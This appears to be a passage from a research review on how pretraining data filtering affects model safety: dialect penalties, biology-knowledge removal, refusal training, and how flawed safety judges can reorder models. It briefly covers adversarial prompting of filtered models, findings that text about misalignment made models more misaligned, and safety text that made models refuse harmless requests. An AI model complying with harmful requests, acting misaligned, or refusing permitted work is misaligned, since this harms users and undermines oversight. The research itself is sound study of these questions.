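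A developer may not want a model to write in African American English at all, and Welbl and colleagues argue that a model has no identity that would entitle it to use reclaimed slurs. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts the text of users who write in the dialect. If its predictions get worse, those users may have to switch to standard English to get good answers. Perplexity is only indirect evidence of this, because a model can understand a phrase it would rarely write. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) reports that language models recognise that matched texts in standard and dialectal English mean the same thing, but still perform worse on the dialectal ones.

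### Does the dialect cost persist in current models?

The gap in perplexity persists. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six post-trained models on tweets in African American English and their translations into Standard American English. Perplexity was 2.4 to 5.1 times as high on the original tweets as on the translations. For Phi-4, it was 123.9 on the originals and 26.7 on the translations, and for Llama 3.1 70B, it was 67.7 and 15.5. Part of the gap may arise because another language model wrote the translations, and such text tends to be easy for models to predict. The study also has no measurements from before post-training, so it can't show whether detoxification contributed.

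*Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed ten families of open models through each stage of training. Replies became more standard for everyone, including users who wrote informally or with British spelling. OLMo-2-7B rarely used features of African American English even before post-training. After DPO, it used them at about 1% of their natural rate by default, but at 57% when asked to reply in the user's dialect. Post-training therefore suppressed the dialect, but the model could still write it.

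Kou and colleagues tested whether DPO treats dialects differently by measuring how it changed the relative probability of two replies with the same content, one in a dialect and one in standard English. In nine of the ten model families, DPO favoured replies in the user's own dialect less when the user wrote in African American English than when the user wrote in standard English. For OLMo-2-7B the effect was only 0.018 per token on the log scale of the loss, but that adds up to roughly a factor of six over a 100-token reply. Fewer than 1% of the prompts in its preference data triggered the dialect detector, so this preference can arise without much dialect in the data. The study did not measure whether users get worse help.

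Reward models are another possible cause. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that they were 4% less accurate on average at matching human preferences on texts in African American English, and that they often preferred the standard version. Yang's results are more mixed. Reward models scored isolated words found only in the dialect higher than words found only in standard English, but penalised longer dialect texts on only some tasks.

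One comparison suggests safety training might even help. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) gave prompts in African American English to Llama 3.1 8B and to a version without safety measures. Without safety measures, accuracy was about 1% lower and the explanations scored 11% higher on a readability scale, meaning they used simpler language. The paper interprets this as a stronger adjustment to the user's dialect. But the comparison covers only replies to dialect prompts, so the version without safety measures may use simpler language for everyone.

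A direct test would compare the same model with and without safety training, on matched prompts in both dialects. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) makes a similar comparison across languages, using a procedure that removes a finished model's safety behaviour without retraining it, and finds that safety training reduces usefulness more in some languages than in others. Researchers could use the same procedure to test African American English, and add human ratings of toxicity to see how much harm the safety training prevents.

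## Does the best mixture change when harm means more than offensive language?

Offensive language is only one of the harms a developer might want to prevent. A model can also explain how to make a virus more dangerous, help with a fraud or recommend a harmful diet. A model trained on no text about a disease also can't help the people who have it. Each of these harms needs its own filter and its own test, and developers' filters do not yet cover them all. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers filtered out sexual content and personal data, and plan to add detection tailored to individual harms.

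### Harmful topics and harmful intent

A filter for self-harm has to distinguish pages that encourage it from pages that help people recover, although both use much of the same vocabulary. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) therefore separate topic from intent. They label a page toxic if it promotes harm, topical if it reports on, analyses or warns about harm, and safe if it does neither. They wrote a long prompt, TTP, that instructs GPT-4o to apply these labels in five categories of harm, and ran it on a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer filtered web corpus. The table gives the percentage of pages with each label in Common Crawl and C4.

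| Category | Common Crawl: toxic | Common Crawl: topical | C4: toxic | C4: topical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hate and violence | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Ideological harm, such as misinformation | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Illegal activities | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Total | 4.1 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 6.8 |

A filter that deleted every page on a harmful topic would work tolerably for sexual content in Common Crawl, where it would remove about one topical page for every four toxic ones. For hate and violence in C4, it would remove about nine topical pages for every toxic one. These ratios are rough, because TTP was least reliable on hate and violence. In that category, it found only 61% of the pages that experts had labelled toxic, and 27% of its flags were wrong. The researchers attribute these errors to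 news reports that quote hateful statements without endorsing them.

Across all categories, TTP found 79% of the toxic pages in this expert-labelled set and Perspective found 51%. The researchers had split the pages into 500-character pieces so that Perspective could score all the text, but the comparison still favours TTP because they had revised the prompt to do well on this set. On separate test sentences from OpenAI, TTP also found more of the harmful text (91% compared with 55%), but Perspective's flags were more often correct (82% compared with 72%).

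Mendu and colleagues also built a test that covers harmful advice and misinformation. Six pretrained models continued its 10,376 openings, which were taken from web pages. When the opening was not toxic, TTP labelled the result toxic in 12.3% of cases, about twice the rate for RealToxicityPrompts under the same procedure. The rates were highest for self-inflicted harm (14.8%) and ideological harm (13.7%), and lowest for hate and violence (7.3%). One model continued a passage about microwave ovens with the claim that their manufacturers had no interest in studying the effects on food and health. The toxic label is debatable, but the sentence contains nothing rude, so a test of offensive language would almost certainly not flag it.

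The rate was 76% after toxic openings. That figure is harder to interpret because TTP judged the opening and the continuation together, and a toxic opening can make the whole text toxic whatever the model adds. The researchers did not train a model on data filtered this way, so it is still unknown whether removing toxic pages and keeping topical ones would reduce harmful advice.

### Removing biological knowledge

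*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering pretraining data could keep models from learning biology relevant to weapons. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were pretrained on 550 billion tokens. The filter selects documents by subject, regardless of tone or intent. It removes any document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which came to 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining. For the last 50 billion tokens, a "strong" version used the same rule, while a "weak" version used a classifier to review the flagged documents and restored nearly half of them. The filtered and unfiltered models were trained on the same number of tokens, so any difference between them comes from the content of the data rather than the amount.

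The outcome measure was WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that experts selected as a harmless stand-in for dangerous information. Random guessing gives 25%.

| Questions | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| 405 that models can guess from the answer options | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| Remaining 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |

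This test has its own measurement problem, because some questions can be answered correctly without being read. Three other language models answered 405 of the questions correctly without seeing the question, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, more than either filtered model scored on the full test. A developer who looked only at the first row would overestimate both how much the filtered models know and how many points the filter removes. The ranking of the two filters also depends on the row. In another version of the test, where the models rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models scored at about chance and the unfiltered model scored 36%.

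The filter did little harm to the model's other abilities. On MMLU, a test of academic subjects, the unfiltered model scored 45.7% and the one with the weak filter scored 44.7%. On three tests of common sense and reading, the filtered model scored the same or slightly higher. The filtered models still did poorly on the filtered subject after further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times the amount that safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

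*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) increased this resistance by filtering out medical text and adding training steps that make the model worse at predicting it. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

Filtering removed facts, but the models could still use such facts, and did not refuse to, when someone supplied them in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included the abstract of a relevant biology paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well.

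### The same result as a success and as a failure

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a more precise filter. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too weak to show dangerous abilities. A document filter deletes a whole page if it is mainly medical. Their token filter works on individual words and phrases, so an article about hydroponic farming that mentions food poisoning might lose only the mention. In one version, the medical tokens stay in the text, but the model is not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

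The researchers compared the two kinds of filter at many thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both filters made models equally bad at predicting medical text, the token-filtered model was better at predicting biology, the related subject they wanted to keep. The largest model trained with the placeholder predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. Both effects grew with model size.

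On two medical exams, the filtered models scored near chance, with no noticeable loss in most other subjects. They also answered ordinary health questions badly. One replied that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer. A language model used as a judge rated the token-filtered models' answers three to four times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's. The paper reports a tenfold fall in correctness in one place and a fall of up to twentyfold in another.

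These results are excellent if medicine is a stand-in for weapons research, but if medicine itself is the subject of interest, they mean the model frightens and misinforms people with minor complaints. The preferred data mixture therefore depends on which construct the test is meant to measure, even though the filter, the model and the test are the same in both cases.

The people who lose the service are often those the text was about. Filters that delete mentions of particular groups could do similar damage. The annotators who worked with Stranisci and colleagues saw problems with both keeping and deleting text. They marked 35 sentences as invitations to substance abuse, including an advertisement for cannabis sweets that none of the four filters had flagged. One annotator objected to deleting a sentence that every guard model had flagged, because a model trained without it would lose "some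 political points of view".

### Compliance with harmful requests

A model can also do harm by agreeing to a request it should refuse. To measure this, researchers count the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, and the filter targets any page that a safety classifier flags as risky. Maini and colleagues rated pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and added their materials one at a time to the pretraining data of 1.7-billion-parameter models.

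| Pretraining data | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Those pages, plus rewritten versions of pages rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| All of the above, plus refusals based on pages rated 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| All of the above, plus articles explaining why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly worse than no filtering. The rewritten pages keep the facts and change the framing. For example, a page about postcards of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the crime to a child. The remaining drop to 8.4% came from warning tags and from SafeBeam, a generation method that discards drafts likely to lead to such a tag. The sequence has no mixture with an equal amount of harmless synthetic text, so part of the gain could come from clean, explanatory writing in general.

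The figures in this table also depend on when the researchers tested the models. They ran the test after giving every model ordinary post-training with safety examples and then training it further on school mathematics problems. Right after the safety examples, all the models they compared did about equally well, so a developer testing them then would have concluded that the pretraining data made no difference. The mathematics training was unrelated to safety, but it undid much of the standard model's training to refuse.

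Sam and colleagues kept these materials the same and varied when the model first saw them. With ordinary text generation, models that read only safe pages for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining usually complied least. With SafeBeam, including the materials from the start worked better, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the warning tag meant. The best schedule therefore depends on how the developer will generate text.

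Models that started on the safety material later also trained on less of it, so the experiment does not fully separate timing from quantity. The researchers note that more material did not consistently make models safer, which suggests that timing itself matters. The models ranked differently on factual knowledge. They answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly when the safety material was included from the start, 10.0% when it was added after 20% of training, 5.8% when it was added after 60%, and 6.0% when they trained only on safe pages. Rewritten pages may contain facts that the safe pages lack, but the model that started at 60% also trained on many rewritten pages and did no better than the one that trained on none.

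### Refusing more without doing less harm

The late-pretraining experiment in *Similar Models Learn Differently* used six copies of a one-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 49 billion tokens. The copies differed only in their last 500 million tokens before post-training, when each was trained on a single kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts.

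After supervised fine-tuning, the copy with safety text refused harmful requests no more often than the copy with web pages. DPO, which here rewarded helpful answers, then reduced the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the copy with web pages and by 24.0 in the copy with safety text. Two further copies were trained on the same safety text and web pages in opposite orders. Averaged over three benchmarks, the copy trained on the safety text last lost about 21 points, compared with about 36 for the copy trained on it first.

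These results count refusals, which the researchers detected by searching the start of each answer for phrases such as "I cannot". A classifier that recognises refusals without such phrases gave similar results, so the finding does not depend on the phrase search. But the copy with safety text also refused more harmless requests, and the same classifier's ratings of how harmful the answers were showed at most a weak difference between the two copies. Refusal counts would therefore lead a developer to add the safety text, even though the harmfulness ratings give little reason to.

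The benefit also shrank as the model's earlier training grew. It was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens of safety text equalled about 1% of its earlier training data, 3.0 points when they equalled 0.1%, and about 0.5 points when the model had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. If the benefit depends on this share, a developer would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text to reach 1% for a model trained on 4 trillion.

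### The conclusions side by side

The table shows which way each study points. "Contested text" is whatever the filter would remove or the researchers added.

| Construct | Study | Filter or change to the data | Outcome measure | Did more or less contested text help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | Li and colleagues | Added 4chan posts | Perspective score after steering or post-training | More, up to a point |
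| Harmful advice and misinformation | Mendu and colleagues | Would remove pages with harmful intent and keep the topic | Share of continuations that TTP labels toxic | Untested |
| Dangerous technical knowledge | O'Brien and colleagues | Removed documents with biological terms | Score on WMDP-Bio | Less |
| Medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge | Rathi and Radford | Removed medical tokens or documents | Medical exams, prediction of medical text | Less |
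| Service to people with health questions | Rathi and Radford | The same | Correctness of answers | More |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Maini and colleagues | Removed or rewrote risky pages | Share of requests the model complied with | More, especially when rewritten |
| Compliance, by timing | Sam and colleagues | Introduced the rewritten pages and refusals at different times | The same | More, but the best start depends on how the model generates text |
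| Keeping refusals through post-training | *Similar Models Learn Differently* | Put safety text last | Fall in refusal rate | More |
| Harmful output after post-training | *Similar Models Learn Differently* | The same | Harm classifier | Little difference |

### Does it matter whether the harm needs information?

O'Brien and colleagues' explanation for the split is that knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, whereas propensities, such as being rude or trying to comply with harmful requests, need no precise information. A model can put together an insult from words it has learned anywhere, so it can still insult people after insults are deleted from its training data, though it may be worse at recognising them. A laboratory procedure is much harder to reconstruct from general reading, so Li and colleagues' argument for 4chan data does not carry over to weapons. More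 text about pathogens might help a model recognise dangerous questions, but it would also give the model the information it needs to answer them.

To test the explanation, O'Brien and colleagues took two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on ordinary data and one on data without toxic and harmful text, and tried to make them comply with harmful requests. The filtered model resisted further training only slightly better and was considerably more vulnerable to one kind of adversarial prompt. This fits the explanation, but the models were about a quarter the size of those in the biology experiment, and the filter, training data and test also differed. A controlled test would remove each kind of text separately from the same corpus and measure both outcomes each time.

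The difference could also come partly from how researchers measure compliance. Suppose a model trained on everything agrees to 39 of 100 requests for dangerous instructions and gives working instructions for 30, while a model trained only on safe pages agrees to 44 and gives working instructions for 10. The second model is worse if a judge counts attempts, but much better if the judge counts instructions that work. In the test on Maini and colleagues' models, the judge considered how correct and specific the answers were as well as whether the model refused, so counting attempts alone can't explain that result.

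The evidence on rewriting supports the explanation more clearly. Maini and colleagues reduced compliance by rewriting risky pages while preserving their facts. On a page about weapons, the facts themselves are dangerous, so the same treatment would improve a model's behavior but leave the dangerous information in place. O'Brien and colleagues tried the opposite, adding biology texts with false facts to the filtered data. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false texts often raised scores on the knowledge tests, perhaps because familiarity with biological language made guessing easier.

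Rathi and Radford's results contradict a stronger version of the argument, that a model must know a subject before it can learn to refuse questions about it. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model that had seen placeholders instead of medical tokens refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other requests. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

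Their explanation is that medical words are unfamiliar to a model that has never learned to predict them, and unfamiliarity is an easy signal to learn. Insults mostly combine familiar words in a hostile way, so they lack this signal. In a further test, the filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, as expected if they recognised medicine only by its unfamiliarity. A developer could use this signal to make a model refuse a whole subject, but probably not to make it refuse one branch and answer questions about another.

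*Similar Models Learn Differently* provides some evidence that models need bad examples to behave well. One of its six model copies was trained on documents about how AI systems should behave, which contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text but few harmful scenarios. That copy kept hardly more of its refusals than the copy trained on web pages. But the copy trained on harmful scenarios also refused more harmless requests, so it may have become more cautious rather than better at recognising harm.

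*Alignment Pretraining* is evidence against a general rule that exposure prevents unwanted propensities, since misalignment is a propensity and training on text about it made models more misaligned. Synthetic text about well-behaved AI helped without any filtering of the rest of the data, and with little loss of general ability. It seems safer to say that filtering alone does little to prevent unwanted propensities than to say that exposure prevents them. What the text says about a behaviour, and whether it presents that behaviour as an example to follow, probably matters as much as the amount of text.

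The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a slightly different distinction, noting that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. The two distinctions lead to the same predictions about biology and rudeness, but to different ones about a single dangerous recipe, because it is precise knowledge and also a very narrow target. The experiments on biology and medicine removed whole subjects, so they don't show whether a filter could remove one recipe and leave the surrounding chemistry intact.

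Some developers will want a model that keeps dangerous knowledge for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes training a model to give hazardous answers only after a special marker and to refuse otherwise. The company running the model inserts the marker, and a user who pastes it into a prompt gets a refusal. This lets trusted users keep access to knowledge that filtering would remove, but it works only while the company controls the marker. Anyone who downloads the model's weights controls the whole input and can insert the marker themselves, whereas a filtered model would still lack the information.

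## Which findings hold whichever measure is used?

A developer choosing between two data mixtures mainly needs to know which one gives the safer model. A toxicity measure can be wrong about how often each model causes harm and still rank them correctly, if its errors affect both models alike.

### When a flawed judge gets the order right

Suppose that a share $h$ of a model's outputs is harmful. The judge flags a share $t$ of the harmful outputs (its true positive rate) and a share $f$ of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). The share of all outputs that it flags is then

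$$o = t\,h + f\,(1-h) = f + (t-f)\,h$$

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this relation to convert a limit on a model's true failure rate into a limit on the rate that an imperfect judge would report. If $t$ and $f$ are the same for models A and B, subtracting one model's observed rate from the other's gives

$$o_A - o_B = (t-f)(h_A-h_B)$$

If a judge flags a fraction $t$ of toxic outputs and a smaller fraction $f$ of non-toxic ones, the observed gap between two models is smaller than the true gap but has the same sign. For example, with $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.05$, two models with true toxicity rates of 10% and 8% have observed rates of 12.5% and 11.0%. Both observed rates are too high and the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.5, but the models are still ranked correctly.

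The order can reverse when the errors differ between the models. In the table, model A always has a true rate of 10% and an observed rate of 12.5%.

| Model B | True rate | $t$ | $f$ | Observed rate | How B looks beside A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes like A | 8% | 0.8 | 0.05 | 11.0% | Safer, correctly |
| Writes more slang | 8% | 0.8 | 0.10 | 15.6% | Less safe, wrongly |
| Words its harm politely | 12% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10.4% | Safer, wrongly |

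Much smaller differences in error would be enough to reverse the ranking. If model B's true rate is 8%, it looks worse than A once its false positive rate passes 6.6%. If its true rate were 2%, its false positive rate would have to pass 11.1%, so errors that would reverse a small difference in harm may not reverse a large one.

Known dialect errors are large enough to reverse a ranking. The classifier that Sap and colleagues tested in 2019 wrongly flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English and 9% of those in white-aligned English. Suppose a judge made these errors and caught 80% of harmful text. If A wrote only white-aligned English, B would look worse than A once about 4% of B's harmless text was in African American English, even though B's true rate is lower.

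Equal errors are especially doubtful when researchers compare data mixtures, because a filter that removes slang or open insults changes how the model writes, and so changes $t$ and $f$ as well as $h$.

### How much do a judge's errors vary?

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) traces the problem to the 1950s, when epidemiologists found that a medical test distorts comparisons between two groups if it is more accurate in one than in the other. Crayton asked six models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, then varied the follow-up prompt and used an automatic scorer to label whether each reply made an unsupported claim.

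In a sample of 288 replies, the scorer looked reliable overall, with an F1 score (which combines precision and the true positive rate) of 0.916. Its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompts, but each prompt had only 48 replies and the differences were not statistically significant.

A larger comparison used 300 matched cases. By the scorer's labels, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points over a neutral prompt. With reference labels from a separate language model, the increase was 2.3 points, which chance could explain. Two other comparisons kept their direction under the reference labels, with one difference shrinking from 11.3 to 7.0 points and the other hardly changing. Because the reference labels did not come from people, these figures measure disagreement between two automatic systems rather than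 the scorer's error.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) found that how much two language-model judges disagreed depended on the model being tested. The judges, GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the same 3,534 medical answers. GPT-5.4 nano labelled 1,147 answers unsafe that Claude labelled safe, and the reverse happened only 15 times. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 nano's unsafe rate was 54 percentage points higher than Claude's, but for Grok 4.3 the two rates differed by less than 5 points. Switching judges therefore changes the measured gap between Gemini and Grok by 49 points.

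The study's main finding depended less on the choice of measure. Prompting the models to consider whether they had enough evidence reduced unsafe answers by 24.7 points according to GPT-5.4 nano and 13.1 points according to Claude. This comparison is between each model's results with and without the prompt, so an error specific to one model probably affects both sets of results.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured $t-f$ directly, with $t$ and $f$ referring to correct answers instead of harmful ones. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, $t-f$ was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. On mathematics questions, the two models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but the judge's raw verdicts showed a gap of 4.6 points in the opposite direction.

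### One set of outputs, several judges

Researchers can test how much a result depends on the judge by rescoring the same outputs. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them with 12 prompts that all used the same definition of harm. The table gives the lowest and highest share of answers judged harmful.

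| Model tested | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every prompt, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for lowest. On average, switching from one prompt to another changed the order of about one of the 15 pairs of models. When Zhang spread the prompts across three judge models, this rose to about two pairs. The changes mostly affected models with similar rates, such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

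Comparing rates from different prompts is much riskier. DeepSeek did worse than Kimi under all 12 prompts, but its lowest rate is below Kimi's highest. A reader who took one figure from each of two papers could therefore conclude that DeepSeek was safer.

These results provide little evidence about offensive language. Harassment is the closest category, and the judge flagged none of the answers to the 25 harassment requests under any prompt. Its verdicts therefore agreed perfectly across prompts, but there was no difference between models to detect.

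Other studies also found that changing the measure reorders models with similar scores but usually not those with widely different scores. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how models handle physical risks, replacing the judge changed no model's accuracy by more than 1.5 points. Three models changed order under one of the two replacement judges, but they had been within 1.9 points of one another.

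*KSAFE-MM* (2026) tested 12 models on Korean safety risks and combined two judges' verdicts in four ways. The most and least vulnerable models were the same under all four, but which judge was stricter depended on the half of the benchmark. On one half, GPT-5 nano judged 33.1% of attacks successful, compared with 24.0% for Qwen3-235B, while on the other half Qwen was slightly stricter. Researchers therefore can't correct for a strict judge by subtracting a fixed amount from every result.

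A judge may also favour its own developer's models. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) used a panel of judges from four providers to compare four models from those same providers, including GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge, and the ranking it gave as sole judge changed when each model was rated only by judges from other providers. The full panel's ranking stayed the same when any one judge was removed. Claude Opus 4.8 was inappropriately confident in 7% to 8% of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 28% to 33%, a difference much larger than the effect of any single judge.

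*UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, compares its automatic judges with human raters. The three judges' scores were closely correlated (above 0.96), and their combined safety rankings matched the human rankings in every comparison. This match makes it less likely that the judges agreed only because they shared the same errors.

### Image models trained on different mixtures

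None of these studies varied the training data, but *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) varied both the data and the judge. The researchers trained the same image-generating model on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. LlavaGuard, an image guard model, had labelled 96,000 of the 7.94 million training images (1.2%) unsafe, in categories such as violence, nudity and hate. The researchers removed these images to make a 0% dataset and repeated them to reach 5% and 9.6%.

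Each trained model then generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from safe prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts, which are meant to elicit unsafe images. The table shows the percentage of images that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe.

| Unsafe share of training data | All prompts | Safe prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6 | 1.2 | 18.3 |
| 1.2% | 20.6 | 0.9 | 22.8 |
| 5% | 25.5 | 1.0 | 28.2 |
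| 9.6% | 26.4 | 0.5 | 29.2 |

Unsafe training images mattered only when someone tried to elicit unsafe output. Their share of the dataset mattered more than their number. The unsafe rate was 26.2% when 96,000 unsafe images were in a dataset of one million, and 20.6% when the same images were in a dataset of 7.94 million.

Friedrich and colleagues used LlavaGuard both to label the training data and to grade the models, so they rescored the output with three other classifiers. On all four, the rate of unsafe output was lowest for the model trained on 0% unsafe images, higher for the 1.2% model and higher still for the 5% model. The researchers do not claim that all four also agree on the order of the 5% and 9.6% models, whose rates differ by only 0.9 points on LlavaGuard. The next table compares the two lowest shares of unsafe training images.

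| Judge | 0% unsafe data | 1.2% unsafe data | Difference in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 16.6% | 20.6% | 4.0 | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.2% | 11.0% | 1.8 | 20% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 19.3% | 22.9% | 3.6 | 19% |
| Stable Diffusion Safety Checker | 9.2% | 12.0% | 2.8 | 30% |

The absolute rates and the differences in points vary about twofold across measures, but the relative increases vary less. The error formula suggests that this is because, when false positives are rare, the observed rate is close to $t\,h$, so dividing one model's rate by the other's cancels $t$. False positives pull the ratio towards 1, and a difference in $t$ between the models would also distort it.

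The difference also persisted when the researchers trained the 0% and 1.2% models from five random starting points each and generated several sets of images. LlavaGuard's rates ranged from 11.4% to 20.1% for the 0% models and from 20.6% to 22.9% for the 1.2% models. The ranges do not overlap, but the spread among the 0% models is about twice the average gap of 4 points between the two groups, so a single pair of models could give a very misleading estimate of how much filtering helps.

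### The unsafe images that remain after filtering

A dataset with 0% unsafe images is clean only according to the labeller used. The four classifiers disagreed widely about the training images. LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% of them, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 12.8%. Llama Guard 3 was the strictest of the four on these images but one of the two most lenient on the generated images. Its strictness therefore depends on the material, like that of the judges in *KSAFE-MM*.

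Friedrich and colleagues therefore removed every image that any of the four had flagged, another 14.7% of the filtered dataset. A model trained on the rest still produced unsafe images 13.6% of the time. When they replaced the mostly AI-generated training images with real photographs that LlavaGuard considered safe, the rate rose to 23.1%. The researchers think the model learns to combine harmless elements into unsafe scenes, which no filter on individual images could prevent.

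However, only LlavaGuard scored these models, so this test varied the filter but not the judge. Under the formula, a judge that wrongly flagged 13.6% of harmless images would give the same result even if the model produced no harmful ones. LlavaGuard flagged only about 1% of images from safe prompts, which is evidence against this explanation. But harmless images from adversarial prompts probably look more like unsafe ones, so LlavaGuard may wrongly flag them more often. People would have to label a sample of these images to settle the question.

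Image quality can also change $t$. Very early in training, the models produced only visual noise, which LlavaGuard never flagged. Later, fine-tuning on about 3,000 attractive, safe pictures raised every model's unsafe rate, perhaps because more realistic images are easier to recognise as unsafe. The models' order stayed the same, but the gap between the 0% and 1.2% models shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3. A finding that holds under four judges may therefore matter much less in practice after further training.

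The results are weaker for hate, the category closest to toxic language. Nudity and sexual content rose clearly with the share of unsafe training data, but hate and self-harm showed no significant trend across the study's seven datasets. LlavaGuard classified 0.57% of images as hateful when none of the training data was unsafe, 0.45% when 1.2% was unsafe, 0.99% when 5% was, and 1.21% when 9.6% was. The researchers suggest that a model needs nudity in its training data to draw it well, while hatefulness depends more on the context of a scene. The study is a good template for research on text, but its results may not carry over to insults.

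### Why agreement between related judges is weak support

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used four classifiers to check a text detoxification result in *Dr. Post-Training*. They trained GPT-Neo, an older language model, by rewarding continuations that a hate speech classifier rated as harmless. They compared standard training, which uses every continuation, with three methods that leave out those likely to work against the goal.

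The researchers' main classifier is an odd choice for English text, since Alexandra Institute's *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection* describes it as a classifier of offensive Danish. It measured average toxicity at 7.0% for the model from standard training, 1.7% for a method that selects continuations once per round of training, and 0.8% and 0.7% for two methods that select again at every update. Only the last method is new in the paper, and it makes a separate selection for each layer of the model. The researchers then used each final model to generate new continuations of the same 500 prompts and scored them with all four classifiers.

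Data selection had a large advantage over standard training on all four toxicity measures. Selecting at every update had a smaller advantage over selecting once per round, but not on every measure. According to the two English toxicity classifiers, models trained with the three selection methods ended up about equally toxic. A developer could therefore conclude that selection helped, but not which selection method was best.

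The four classifiers were not all independent checks. One supplied the reward, so training directly lowered its score. The Danish classifier was trained on different labels but may miss much English abuse. The two English classifiers were both trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments, so they probably share mistakes about dialects and identity words.

Agreement between two classifiers is weaker evidence of toxicity when they make the same errors. Suppose 5% of texts are toxic, and each classifier catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of harmless texts. A text that one classifier flags has a 30% chance of being toxic. If their errors are independent, a text that both flag has a 77% chance. If they always make the same errors, the chance remains 30%.

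Toxicity classifiers trained on the same labels can make the same errors when comparing models. If one wrongly ranks a model as more toxic because the model uses more slang, another probably will too. Their agreement suggests that the result isn't specific to one classifier, but it doesn't show that the labels were right.

Several detoxification papers check their results with a second toxicity classifier. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) used Detoxify as its main toxicity classifier and found that its scores had a correlation of 0.91 with Perspective's on one set of outputs. The paper presents this as evidence that the choice of classifier did not bias the results, although Detoxify was also trained on Jigsaw's data. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) trained its detoxifier on Jigsaw's labels and evaluated it with Perspective. A second,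 open classifier gave the same relative results. This agreement guards against later changes to Perspective, but not necessarily against errors in the labels.

Using language models from different companies does not guarantee independence either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on the logical relation between pairs of sentences, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

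$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges provided as much information as 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right in almost every such case. The figures for toxicity may differ, and the correlation could well be higher among classifiers trained on the same labels.

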